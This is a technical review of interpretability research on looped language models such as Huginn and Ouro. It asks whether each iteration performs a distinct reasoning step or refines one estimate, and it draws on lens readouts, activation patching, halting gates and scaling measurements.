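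A model can also refine gradually within each loop and still make larger changes between loops. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 on web text. It had three separate loops, which repeated layer 4, then layers 5 and 6 together, then layer 7. Within each loop, the change per iteration shrank quickly over the first five to ten iterations. The change from one loop to the next was much larger than the average change within a loop.

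Pappone and colleagues describe this as fine refinement within a slower drift. If such a model reached distinct intermediate conclusions, the jumps between loops would be the natural place to look for them. But the jumps may come partly from the fresh random noise that each loop received. The researchers also studied only one small model, and they acknowledge that their evidence describes the geometry of its states, not the mechanism behind them. Huginn has only one loop, so it has no jumps between loops.

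### Algorithms that refine

Gradient descent is both an algorithm and a form of refinement. It follows a fixed rule, and a researcher could check that each iteration of a looped model applies that rule once. Such a model would technically show step alignment. But the values 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625 are all estimates of the same number. Someone who read them would learn the approximate answer, but nothing about how the model reached it. Refinement doesn't produce a sequence of distinct intermediate conclusions, such as the 6 that comes before the 7 in 2\*3+1.

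Nor does a fixed point rule out such a sequence. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, p for the product and q for half the final answer. In each iteration, the block sets p to 2\*3 and q to (p+1)/2, using the p from the previous iteration. Starting from zeros, the state changes as follows:

| | p | q | Answer (2q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After iteration 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
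| After iteration 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 7 |
| After iteration 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 7 |

This is a contraction with L = 0.5, because a difference in p produces half that difference in the next q, and a difference in q has no effect. The state reaches its fixed point in two iterations, computing the product in the first and the sum in the second. So the fact that Huginn settles doesn't show that it works without steps.

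Contraction does limit how long such a chain can be. If each result depends on the one before, a change in the first result can change the eighth by at most L^7 times as much, which is 1/128 for L = 0.5 but about 48% for L = 0.9. A strongly contracting model would have to keep the later results of a long chain at a very small scale, where noise could easily obscure them, while a weakly contracting model would not have this problem.

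The sum (4+17)\*2+7, with intermediate results 21 and 42 and answer 49, shows where the two accounts differ.

| | One step per iteration | Refinement of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| After one iteration | 21 is readable; the answer is still a guess | A rough answer, perhaps somewhere from 40 to 60; no 21 |
| After two iterations | 42 is readable; the model would still answer wrongly if stopped | A narrower range around 49; no 42 |
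| After many iterations | 49, unchanged since the third iteration if the model can hold it | 49, with smaller and smaller changes |
| With a longer sum | One more iteration for each extra operation | More iterations only if the first estimate is worse |

Both accounts predict the same state after many iterations, so measurements taken after a model has settled can't distinguish them. Measurements from the first few iterations can, if the model hasn't already reached its answer by then. This test is reasonable for Huginn, which has four layers per iteration. Ouro could finish all three operations in its first iteration and use the rest to confirm 49, so testing it would require measurements between the layers of that iteration.

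## Do the iterations of models trained on text show steps?

Huginn is a reasonable model to examine for steps because its block is short. Lu and colleagues ran it for 16 iterations on 2,000 questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", each with three one-digit numbers. To stop the model from writing out its reasoning, they told it to return only the final answer and showed it four examples containing only questions and answers. Huginn answered 19% correctly.

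### Two digits that rise together

Lu and colleagues started with about 380 correct answers and kept 67 in which the intermediate and final results were two different single digits, so that they could follow each as one token. They decoded the hidden state in every iteration and recorded the rank of both digits among all the tokens in the vocabulary. For 2\*3+1, a model that works in steps should move 6 up the ranking first and 7 some iterations later.

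Instead, both digits climbed quickly over the first few iterations, and on average the final result ranked above the intermediate one. In most examples, the two also swapped places at around iteration 6. The researchers suggest that Huginn might be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate result, but they did not test this.

Of the five patterns, refinement fits this result best and one step per iteration fits it worst, since the answer was a strong candidate almost from the start. But the result doesn't show that Huginn computed the 6. Any digit would probably rise early after four examples with numerical answers, and the comparison token was "the" rather than an unrelated digit. Averaging could also hide a real order if the product led at different iterations on different questions. The 67 questions are the easiest part of a test that the model mostly fails, so they are weak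 evidence either way.

The logit lens and the coda lens can give opposite readings of the same layer, so Lu and colleagues used the logit lens at the core's third layer and the coda lens at the fourth, where each gave interpretable results. Neither showed the intermediate result appearing before the final answer. Over 100 questions, the rank of Huginn's final answer rose and fell with each pass through the four layers, whereas ordinary models tend to approach their answers smoothly from layer to layer. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of a hidden chain of thought, but that their tools could have missed a subtler one.

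### Word problems without written working

If iterations carried out steps, extra iterations should help most on problems that need several steps. GSM8K problems typically take two to eight. When Lu and colleagues again had Huginn answer directly, it scored 3.11% with four iterations, 4.47% with eight and 4.93% with 32, and no better with up to 256. When Huginn wrote out its reasoning, it scored 24.87% under strict scoring, which requires a set answer format, and 38.13% under more flexible scoring.

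If each iteration did one step, 32 would be plenty for these problems, so the plateau is evidence against a hidden chain of steps that grows with the number of iterations. It is weaker evidence about how Huginn solves the few problems it gets right. Huginn answers one question in twenty correctly, so it may be unable to do the individual steps without writing them out, and would then have no steps to chain together.

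Ouro does better at the same task. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) found that 6.5% of Ouro-1.4B's direct answers were correct after one iteration, 20.0% after two, 22.5% after three and 23.0% after four. If each iteration added a fixed number of steps, longer problems should become solvable at later iterations, and accuracy should keep rising. Instead, most of the gain came from the second iteration, which also improved Ouro's scores on benchmarks without arithmetic. That looks more like a general improvement in the hidden state than one more step of a calculation.

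### When a token stops changing

Olszowiec and colleagues ran the widest survey so far, taking readings from eight looped models at every iteration. The models were Huginn, Parcae, four versions of Ouro (two sizes, each with a Thinking variant), and two that other researchers had converted from ordinary models: Rec-OLMo, from OLMo 2, and LoopUS, from Qwen3-1.7B. Each model wrote answers to maths problems, simple arithmetic questions and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. For each token of the answer, the researchers found the first iteration from which the model's top choice stayed the same.

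| Model | Iterations run | Answer tokens settled at iteration 1 | Iteration by which 90% had settled | Accuracy at predicting the prompt's next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 80% | 2 to 5 | best at iteration 3 or 4, then falls |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 76% | 2 to 4 | best at 1 or 2 on most prompt sets |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 89% | 1 to 2 | best at 4, then falls |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 85% | 2 to 3 | best at 1 or 2 on most prompt sets |
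| Parcae | 8 | 88% | 2 to 3 | flat after the first few |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 88% | 1 to 2 | flat after the first few |
| LoopUS | 20 | 33% | 2 | flat after 2 |
| Huginn | 16 | 33% | 8 to 11 | rises until 8 to 10, then flat |

The third column gives the average over four sets of prompts, and the fourth column gives the range. In six of the eight models, between 76% and 89% of answer tokens settled at the first iteration. Later iterations mostly raised the models' confidence. In those six models, 73% to 88% of the change in the predicted probabilities came after the top token had settled, and the gap between the top two tokens kept growing.

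For most tokens, then, the six models do not perform one reasoning step per iteration. Their behaviour is consistent with refining a first estimate that is usually already right. It is also consistent with a constant number of steps per iteration if the first iteration completes all the steps the token needs, as Ouro's long block would allow.

Huginn was the exception. Its top choice changed 1.4 to 1.7 times per token, far more often than in any other model, and it took 8 to 11 iterations for 90% of its tokens to settle. This may be partly because a prediction from Huginn has passed through only eight layers after one iteration, counting the opening and closing ones, compared with 24 in Parcae. Huginn reaches 24 layers at its fifth iteration. But the number of layers can't be the whole explanation, because 88% of Rec-OLMo's tokens had settled after 14 layers, while only 33% of LoopUS's had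 settled after 28.

Huginn settles gradually, as we would expect from refinement. Reasoning steps at an irregular pace could also produce this pattern, if the top choice changed whenever the model finished a step. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to know which tokens should have come first, and nobody knows that for ordinary answers.

One measurement did show different iterations doing different work in some models. Olszowiec and colleagues gave the models short passages that stated the answer to a question, followed by the question itself. At the first iteration, no model's last prompt token paid more attention to the stated answer than it would have if it spread its attention evenly over the text. Within two more iterations, Ouro-1.4B raised that attention 16-fold, to about twice the even level, and Huginn reached a similar level more slowly. This could be an ordered process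 in which the model first identifies what information the question requires and then locates it in the passage. But Parcae and Rec-OLMo stayed at the even level throughout, and LoopUS ended far below it.

Individual attention heads kept much the same roles in every iteration in all eight models. Like the stages that repeat in every iteration, this means iterations could still be reasoning steps, but it is evidence against the idea that one iteration retrieves facts and another does the arithmetic.

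### Written answers and the tokens that settle late

These figures describe tokens inside written answers, so they are limited evidence about hidden reasoning. A model that writes out its working needs little computation for each token, so we should expect most tokens to settle early whether or not the model can chain steps without writing them down. The measure also tracks the model's own final choice rather than the correct one, so a token that settles at the first iteration may be wrong.

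The few tokens that settle late can still determine the answer. If 88% of tokens settle at the first iteration, later iterations change about 24 tokens in a 200-token solution. *LoopCD* (2026) examined which tokens were hard for Huginn across 600 GSM8K problems, and these were often numbers, arithmetic operators and words that mark a new reasoning step. If Huginn's iterations show steps, they are more likely to do so at these tokens than at the average token.

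Models that write out long solutions can depend heavily on the later iterations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which a question counted as solved if either of two sampled answers was correct. A variant called Ouro-RLTT solved 38% of the questions with one iteration per token, 84% with two, 86% with three and 80% with four. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking solved 18% with one iteration and 70% with four. An early mistake can lead to others later in the answer, so a modest improvement per token can make a large difference to the whole answer. Olszowiec and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, because they ran every iteration for every token.

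### Accuracy and the iteration budget

The last column of the table comes from a different test, which measures how accurately each iteration predicts the next token of the prompt. Both base versions of Ouro were trained with four iterations and did best at iterations 3 and 4. When they ran for six, accuracy fell, in one case from 60.5% to 58.0% for Ouro-1.4B. Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that Ouro has learned a pipeline of four stages rather than a process that keeps improving.

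The result doesn't require the iterations to be steps, although the word "pipeline" suggests them. Refinement can also fail when a model runs for more iterations than it trained with, particularly if it never re-reads its prompt. The Thinking versions trained with the same number of iterations but did not show the same peak. They read the prompt best at the first or second iteration on most sets. By the last iteration, the smaller one had changed 9.1% of its predictions from right to wrong and 7.0% from wrong to right.

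The models that re-read their prompt levelled off instead of getting worse. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 62.0%, and 95% of that gain came within the first 8 to 10 iterations. Either refinement towards a fixed point or a chain of steps that ends by then would produce this plateau.

Much of a maths problem's text depends on the writer's phrasing, so a model can predict the next word of a prompt well without solving the problem. The iteration that best predicts the prompt may therefore differ from the one that best computes an answer. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, later iterations predicted the prompt's words less well but solved many more questions.

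### Harder problems

If iterations correspond to reasoning steps, a problem that needs a longer chain of steps should keep a model's answer unsettled for more iterations, unless the model does the whole chain in the first iteration. Olszowiec and colleagues used maths problems at five levels of difficulty. The number of times the top choice changed per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest problems, and the share of tokens whose hidden state settled differed by less than three percentage points. The one exception was Huginn on simple arithmetic, where the top choice changed 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers.

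This is weaker evidence against steps than it appears, because a harder maths problem mainly needs a longer written solution, and each token of that solution may be no harder to predict. A three-digit sum requires more computation within a single token, and on those sums Huginn's prediction did take more iterations to settle.

Difficulty has a clearer effect in models trained only on calculation. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained small four-layer blocks with up to six iterations on arithmetic modulo 23, with expressions of up to ten operations. The model stayed uncertain for more iterations on expressions with more operations. But when the loss gave more weight to early iterations, stopping once the model was confident gave 99% accuracy after about 1.5 iterations on average. If this model does the operations in sequence, it must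 do several per iteration on longer expressions.

In Huginn and Ouro, Wang and Reid found that harder types of task needed more iterations before the answer became readable. When Ouro added 47 and 38, a rough total, "eighty", was readable from the second iteration, but the exact answer settled only in the fourth, which is a good example of refinement. The survey of eight models may have found flat results on maths problems because it compared difficulty levels within one kind of task, while Wang and Reid compared different kinds.

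### Changing an answer and improving it

A model's answer can keep changing between iterations without getting better. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, took 128 four-option questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and scored the options after each of Huginn's 32 iterations. The table compares the answer at an earlier iteration with the answer at iteration 32.

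| Compared with iteration 32 | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Swaps between wrong answers | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 25 | 10 | 31 | +11.7 points |
| Iteration 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 | +13.3 points |
| Iteration 8 | 18 | 12 | 26 | +4.7 points |
| Iteration 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | −1.6 points |

After iteration 4, Huginn changed its answer on 61 of the 128 questions and gained only 17 correct answers. By iteration 16, this net gain had disappeared. On ARC-Challenge, a harder version of the science questions in ARC-Easy, Huginn showed no clear gain from any starting point, and its final score of 27 out of 128 was below the 32 expected from guessing. Because Huginn had to answer with the letter of an option, these scores may partly reflect trouble matching letters to answers.

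Luo and Yu tested whether Huginn's later iterations only strengthened the choice it had already made. They took the changes in the four options' scores between an intermediate iteration and the last one, and reassigned them to the options in all 24 possible orders. On MMLU, the leading option stayed in front 78.1% of the time with the real changes, and would have done so 82.3% of the time with the shuffled ones. Huginn's later iterations therefore displaced the leading option slightly more often than shuffled changes would have. Ouro showed no clear difference.

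So Huginn changes its answers to some questions, as well as becoming more certain of them. Both refinement and irregular steps allow this, but neither explains why about half of the changes after iteration 4 were from one wrong answer to another. If a model's answer was wrong because it was still partway through a correct chain of reasoning, it should usually end with the right one.

In Ouro, the last iterations add little on multiple-choice questions. Popescu and colleagues let the model stop early and compared the results with all four iterations. Ouro-1.4B scored 84.0% on ARC-Easy with four iterations and 82.4% when its exit gate stopped it after an average of 2.5. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it scored 75.6% with four and 75.1% with an average of 3.2. The score fell more on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, dropping from 43.0% to 39.4% when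 they cut the average to about two.

*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) points out that making one stopping decision per question differs from making one per token of a written answer. It cites an engineering test, posted on GitHub without peer review, in which Ouro-1.4B lost 7.35 points on GSM8K when its gate cut the iterations to about 55%. The saving on short answers may not carry over to long ones.

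In the survey of eight models, Ouro's exit gate fired 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the answer token had settled. This doesn't by itself show that the late iterations matter, since a gate can run late because of how it learned to stop. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters in which the gate estimated that tokens needed fewer than half of the iterations, but under the usual stopping rule tokens still ran almost all of them. Training had rewarded a weighted mixture of predictions from every iteration, never the single prediction at which a token would stop.

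### What one more iteration is worth

If iterations chained steps that a model could not otherwise take, we might hope that repeating a block would be worth nearly as much as adding new layers. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured this on web text. They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight iterations, and made the block smaller as the number of iterations grew so that every model had an effective depth of 20. They then fitted a formula in which a looped model with r iterations behaves like an ordinary model of this size:

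effective parameters = N(once) + r^φ × N(loop)

N(once) is the number of parameters in the layers that run once, and N(loop) is the number in the repeated block. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, repeating the block would add nothing. The estimate of φ was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, running a block four times is worth about 1.9 blocks but takes as much computation as four. By the same formula, the second iteration adds 0.38 of a block, the third 0.28 and the fourth 0.23. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four iterations predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion.

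This measures average success at predicting text, which contains few long chains, so it can't show how an iteration works. It does show that a model trained on text gets only part of the possible benefit from each repetition. That benefit also depends on the training method. When Schwethelm and colleagues computed weight updates from only the last few iterations, φ fell to 0.38, although the prediction loss improved. Huginn was trained with this shortcut, so its small gains from extra iterations may be partly due to its training method and not only to the limits of looping.

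Other groups also found that most of the benefit came from the second iteration. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that the second iteration changed its coding models' predictions the most, and that gains shrank afterwards while each iteration carried a fixed penalty specific to the design. *SMELT* (2026) compared models with the same computing budget and found a lower loss with two iterations than with three or four. Models with more iterations had to be narrower to fit the budget, so a third iteration might still help a model of fixed size.

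Model size also matters. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) added loops to models that had already finished training and found a gain with 0.8 billion parameters but none with 4 billion. The larger model still had room to improve, since it solved fewer than half of the benchmark problems and an ordinary model with 9 billion parameters scored 7.9 points higher. If looping mainly makes up for missing layers, the smaller model would gain more, as it did here. However, the blocks in these models were trained to run only once, so the result may not apply to a large model trained with a loop from the start. The models in the survey of eight had only 1.3 to 3.5 billion parameters, so they can't settle how a much larger looped model would use its iterations.

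## When do intermediate results appear in order in a language model's iterations?

In most looped models trained on text, the prediction for each token settles early, and later iterations mainly strengthen it. In a few experiments, though, intermediate results appeared in order. Some used models trained only on text, others briefly trained a model on a task with known steps, and others trained hidden states to match written reasoning.

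Longer ordered sequences are stronger evidence because they are less likely to occur by chance. Two results that become readable at unrelated times will be in the right order half the time, while eight will be in the right order about once in 40,320 tries. A long sequence can also show whether results appear at a regular pace, which step alignment requires and a single ordered pair can't show. For example, if the third result appears at iteration 3 and the fourth at iteration 4, we can predict where to look for the fifth.

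### The boot-shaped country

Wang and Reid looked for intermediate results using the Jacobian lens, which reads a hidden state through its average effect on a later layer, called the target. Averaging across passages of text mostly cancels the effects that differ between passages and keeps the consistent ones.

They treated each use of a repeated layer as a separate layer, and first built a lens with the end of the whole computation as its target. For the first three iterations, this lens returned punctuation, because almost every effect cancels when the average spans so many layers. They then built a separate lens for each iteration, with the end of that iteration as its target, and these lenses returned meaningful words.

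One prompt was "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the middle layers of Ouro's first iteration, the lens returned only words such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In the second iteration it returned "Italy", which is not in the prompt, and it still returned "Italy" in the third and fourth.

Ouro had to compute only one of these results, Italy, because "boots" restates the prompt. A chain of steps would also require the currency to become readable after the country. Wang and Reid tracked the country on this prompt, but not the currency.

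The evidence for this order also comes from very few prompts. They describe three for Ouro, and only the riddle shows one concept replacing another. When they asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, Paris was already the top word at the end of the first iteration. The third prompt, the sum of 47 and 38, was the earlier example of refinement.

Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira when a reworded riddle asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. For each iteration, Wang and Reid counted the combinations of layer and token position where a concept was among the strongest. The count for "euro", a tempting wrong answer, peaked at 259 in the second iteration and then fell to 188, while the count for "Italy" rose steadily from 177 to 390. Both concepts were present while their balance shifted, which is closer to gradual refinement than to one step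 following another.

### Ouro rebuilds the country in each iteration

If Ouro's iterations formed a chain, one iteration would compute Italy and the next would start from it. Wang and Reid tested whether Italy carries over from one iteration to the next. They took a hidden state containing Italy from the second iteration and used an average matrix to predict its effect on the middle of the third, where Italy was also present. Only about a tenth of the expected signal arrived, no more than for a control concept. In the ordinary model Qwen3.6-27B, the same procedure showed the concept persisting over 39 layers.

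They attribute this to the loss at the end of every iteration, which turns the state into a next-token prediction, so the next iteration has to rebuild the concept. But the matrix only captures linear effects, so the concept of Italy might pass to the next iteration in a form that this test misses.

They also took questions whose answer depends on an intermediate concept, such as a country, replaced that concept with another in the middle layers, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Each category in the table had 48 trials.

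| Iterations in which they replaced the concept | Countries | Months | Animals | Numbers | All 192 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 73 (38%) |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 40 (21%) |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 48 (25%) |

For months and animals, changing only the second iteration rarely had a lasting effect. In the failed trials, the new answer's median rank was 7 at the end of that iteration but fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place. Single patches in Ouro are hard to interpret because later iterations can rebuild the original answer in this way.

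Replacing the country in the fourth iteration alone changed 30 of 48 answers, almost as many as replacing it in all three. If Ouro had found the country in one iteration and used it in the next, a change this late should have had no effect. So Ouro seems to go from the country to the answer again in its last iteration.

Ouro also had most of these answers almost immediately. Without any intervention, the original answer had a median rank between 1 and 3 after the first iteration and 1 after the second. If the intermediate concept appears before the answer, it would usually do so within the 48 layers of the first iteration. The boot riddle seems to be a harder question that needed more than one iteration.

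### Huginn recomputes its answer from the prompt

In Huginn, the lens works only over about two iterations (eight layers), so Wang and Reid placed targets at several points along its 16 iterations. When they asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, Tokyo was the top word by the second or third iteration, and it was still the top word shortly before each later target, including in iterations 14 and 15.

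The answer could persist because the hidden state stores it or because Huginn keeps recomputing it from the re-injected prompt. One experiment tested this by weakening the re-injected prompt from a chosen iteration onwards while leaving the hidden state alone. With the re-injected prompt at a quarter of its normal strength or less, Huginn's next word changed for all eight prompts tested, even when only the last four iterations were affected. When the prompt was removed entirely from iteration 8 onwards, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within that iteration and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

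In the second test, they used three pairs of prompts that differed in one word. Partway through the computation, they began re-injecting the other prompt of the pair. Huginn gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 combinations of pair, direction and starting iteration, even when the swap came as late as iteration 12. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one ranked near first within about four.

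On these prompts, Huginn doesn't depend on a long chain of results built up since the first iteration, because it could start again at iteration 12 and still finish. It may still use a short chain, since the new answer took about four iterations, or 16 layers, to emerge. The test used only three pairs of simple prompts, so we don't know whether Huginn handles longer problems the same way.

Huginn wrongly answered "the euro" to the riddle about the currency before 2002, and "Italy" and related words appeared at only five combinations of layer and position in its computation. It was also weak at two-hop questions in general, answering 25 of 90 correctly, compared with 43 for Ouro. Replacing the intermediate concept produced the matching answer in only five of 90 trials for Huginn, compared with 26 for Ouro. Because Huginn seldom makes the second hop, there are few chances to see two hops in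 order, so the missing sequence may be due more to Huginn's limited ability than to looping.

### A letter passed eight times

Wu and colleagues gave Ouro-2.6B a task with a longer known sequence of intermediate results. The prompt contains ten shuffled sentences, such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob", that together link ten people in a circle. Ouro must reply with only the name of the person who has the letter after a given number of transfers. If the letter starts with Alice and goes to Bob, Carol, David, Emma, Frank, Grace, Henry and Iris in that order, the answer after eight transfers is Iris.

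They first fine-tuned Ouro for 200 updates of eight examples each, using questions with one to four transfers. The loss on the task applied only to the answer at the fourth iteration. They then froze Ouro's weights and inserted a linear layer before the second, third and fourth iterations:

h(t+1) = F(J(h(t)))

Here F is Ouro's block and J is the new layer, which multiplies the vector at each token by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Like the maps in their graph experiments, J processes each token separately, so the block must look up who passed the letter to whom. They trained J on questions with one to eight transfers.

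On 256 questions with eight transfers, the fine-tuned model got none right without J and 251 right with it. Activation patching on attention was used to find out how J produced this improvement. The same question was run with and without J, and either the attention patterns of 16 heads in the fourth iteration or their values, which are the content the heads read from tokens, were copied between the two runs.

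| Run | Correct answers out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Without J | 0 |
| With J | 251 |
| Without J, with attention patterns copied from the run with J | 248 |
| With J, with attention patterns copied from the run without J | 0 |
| Without J, with only the values copied from the run with J | 0 |
| Without J, with patterns copied from the wrong iteration | 0 |

Copying the patterns reproduced almost all of J's effect, which means J worked mainly by changing where these heads read in the prompt. The heads are in the last seven of the block's 48 layers, so the decisive lookup happens near the end of the final iteration.

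A second test suggests that the heads find the sentence about whoever holds the letter after seven transfers and read who receives it next. Wu and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which the letter follows the same route for seven transfers and then goes to different people. For example, the seventh transfer takes it to Henry in both prompts, but he passes it to Iris in the first and to Jack in the second. The second prompt's own question starts with someone else and has a third answer. When they copied the heads' attention patterns from the first run into the second, Ouro answered "Jack" in 71% of cases. When they copied the heads' complete output, it answered "Iris" in 94%.

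This is good causal evidence for the last transfer, and better than the riddle, because it changes what Ouro uses to find the answer. It doesn't show how Ouro reached the seventh holder. Eight transfers in four iterations would average two per iteration, but the tests don't establish who Ouro has as the holder after each iteration. Eight transfers forward around a circle of ten also lead to the same person as two transfers back, so Ouro may not have needed eight lookups. And since Ouro failed all of these questions without J, the result shows that it can learn to do this, but not that it does so with ordinary text.

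### Training Ouro to produce one result per iteration

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues changed what the training signal rewarded. Each input is a list of 24 words that form 12 pairs of opposites. Each step deletes the leftmost pair of opposites that are next to each other. In "hot near far cold open closed", the first step deletes "near far", which brings "hot" and "cold" together. The second step deletes "hot cold", and the third deletes "open closed".

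One copy of Ouro was trained with a loss at every iteration to name the first deleted pair after the first iteration, the second after the second, and so on through the fourth. Another copy was trained with a loss only after the last iteration, to name whichever deletion the question asked about. The first copy learned to name one deletion per iteration. The second answered 255 of 256 questions correctly by the third iteration, including 63 of 64 about the fourth deletion, so it can't have been making one deletion per iteration.

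The first copy clearly shows step alignment in a model pretrained on text, though only over four steps, and the alignment appeared because the training loss required it. The regular pace also made the model harder to extend. Wu and colleagues froze both copies and trained a linear layer for each on questions about up to eight deletions, still with four iterations. On the fifth to eighth deletions, the copy trained only on final answers was right 98.0% of the time, compared with 7.8% for the copy trained step by step. The comparison used only one model per method, but it agrees with their results on small graph models.

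Wu and colleagues also made a looped model from Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, by running its 36 layers repeatedly. They fine-tuned it to apply up to four simple operations, such as doubling a number, in four iterations. Adding a linear layer between iterations then let it apply up to eight operations in eight iterations. On questions with five to eight operations, the model was right 25.6% of the time after four iterations and 89.7% after all eight. On shorter questions, it was always right after four iterations.

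This suggests that longer chains need more iterations, as they would if the model worked through the steps at a regular pace. But the evidence concerns only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the model held 16, then 32, then 64 when it doubled 8 three times.

### Training on written reasoning steps

Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, trained hidden states to match the steps of a written solution. Their method, LOTUS, puts 150 blank tokens between the question and the answer, divided into six blocks of 25. Each block stands for one step of the solution, and six blocks are enough for 99% of GSM8K problems. The whole language model then runs over the blank tokens repeatedly:

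h(t) = F(b + h(t−1))

Here h(t) holds the hidden states of all 150 blank tokens after iteration t, b is their starting vectors, and F is the language model, which can attend to the question at every iteration. Training uses six iterations. After the last one, a loss rewards the output layer for predicting the first written step from the first block, the second from the second block, and so on. For 2\*3+1, it should predict 2\*3=6 from the first block and 6+1=7 from the second. Another loss rewards the correct final answer.

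LOTUS has as many iterations as blocks, but each iteration updates all six blocks together instead of completing one step. The steps are in order across the token positions, while the iterations refine the whole solution at once. The step loss applies only after the last iteration, so training doesn't prevent the fifth step from becoming readable before the second.

With Llama 3.2 3B as the language model, Fan and colleagues measured how accuracy on GSM8K depends on the number of iterations.

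| Iterations | Trained with six, stopped after this many | Trained with this many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | not reported |
| 2 | 40.0% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 63.5% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 68.7% | 68.1% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 7 | 69.3% | not reported |

For comparison, the same language model scored 71.5% when trained to write out its reasoning and 38.3% when trained to answer directly. LOTUS therefore needs several iterations. But its accuracy, like Huginn's, is averaged over many problems, so we can't tell from it whether each iteration completes another step or all six blocks improve together.

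A variant called LOTUS-aux is trained to produce one reasoning step per iteration. During training, a separate decoder must reproduce the first written step from the first block alone after the first iteration, then the second step from the second block alone after the second iteration, and so on. In the larger model, this variant scored 69.9%, about the same as standard LOTUS, so one step per iteration is a workable training target at that size. In the much smaller GPT-2, it scored 35.5%, against 44.1% for the standard version.

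Even this schedule only limits how late the model can compute each step. The model updates every block in every iteration, so it could work out the third step in the first iteration, before the decoder reads it in the third. The model can also revise the first block after the decoder has read it.

Other methods come closer to taking one step at a time. SIM-CoT, by Wei and colleagues (2025), produces its hidden thoughts one after another and trains each to match one written step. Fan and colleagues report that it scored 62.3% with the same 3-billion-parameter model. SIM-CoT gives each step one hidden token and LOTUS gives it 25, so this score doesn't show that working in order hurts accuracy. With a single token per step, LOTUS scored 49.7%.

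### Do the decoded steps produce the answer?

After training, Fan and colleagues applied the output layer to the final state of the blank tokens on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The token from the written solution was the top prediction 70.9% of the time and among the top five 85.8% of the time. The states also contained traces of other solutions. Of the numbers that occur only in an alternative solution, 64.0% were among the top five predictions somewhere in the blocks. In one example, the dataset's solution and an alternative both led to 108, and the alternative's intermediate results, 24 and 18, were also readable.

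LOTUS computes its answer from the hidden states, not from these decoded steps, which the output layer produces only for training and analysis. Fan and colleagues conclude that the hidden states are transparent and aligned with the written reasoning, but their analyses decode the steps without altering them. The decoded steps could therefore be a by-product that the answer doesn't depend on. A causal test would change the value held in one block's state from 24 to 25 and check whether the final answer changed accordingly.

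Their comparison of training losses gives some reason for doubt. A LOTUS model trained only on final answers still solved 63.3% of the problems, but its top prediction matched the written solution only 9.4% of the time. Adding the step loss raised accuracy by 6.7 points and the match rate by more than 60 points, so most of the model's accuracy didn't depend on the output layer being able to read the steps. Training on the steps alone gave a match rate of only 9.1%, so the steps became readable only when the two losses were combined.

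The model trained only on answers may have carried out much the same steps in another form, in which case the step loss mainly made them readable. Or it may have solved the problems differently, and the step loss may have added a written solution alongside whatever produces the answer. Accuracy and decoding can't distinguish these possibilities, because the model trained with the step loss would give correct answers and readable steps in both cases.

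## Could the steps be there and the instruments miss them?

Most tests of Huginn and Ouro have found few intermediate results appearing in order. This may be because the models don't work in steps, or because the tests examined the wrong iterations or used the wrong readout. A flexible enough tool can also show apparent steps in a model that has none.

### Testing after the work is done

One way to test whether iterations do distinct work is to skip one and check whether the answer changes. Another is to measure how similar successive iterations are. If each iteration performed its own step, skipping one should change the answer, and successive iterations should differ. Zhang and colleagues prove that both tests are uninformative once the hidden state has settled.

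The proof is short. Write G(h) for one iteration on a given prompt, and suppose that the state reaches a fixed point h\* after iteration s. By definition,

G(h\*) = h\*

so applying G once more, or five times more, still gives h\*. A run that skips a few iterations after s therefore ends at h\*, as the full run does, and gives the same answer. Every iteration after s also receives the same input, so it performs the same computation. Any measure of that computation, such as its attention pattern or the features active in it, must agree from one iteration to the next. The argument places no condition on the states before iteration s, which could hold a perfect sequence of steps or nothing of the kind.

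For example, the two-number block that solved 2\*3+1 computes the product in its first iteration and the answer in its second, then keeps that answer. If it runs for eight iterations, skipping the fifth changes nothing, as would be the case for a block that recalled 7 immediately.

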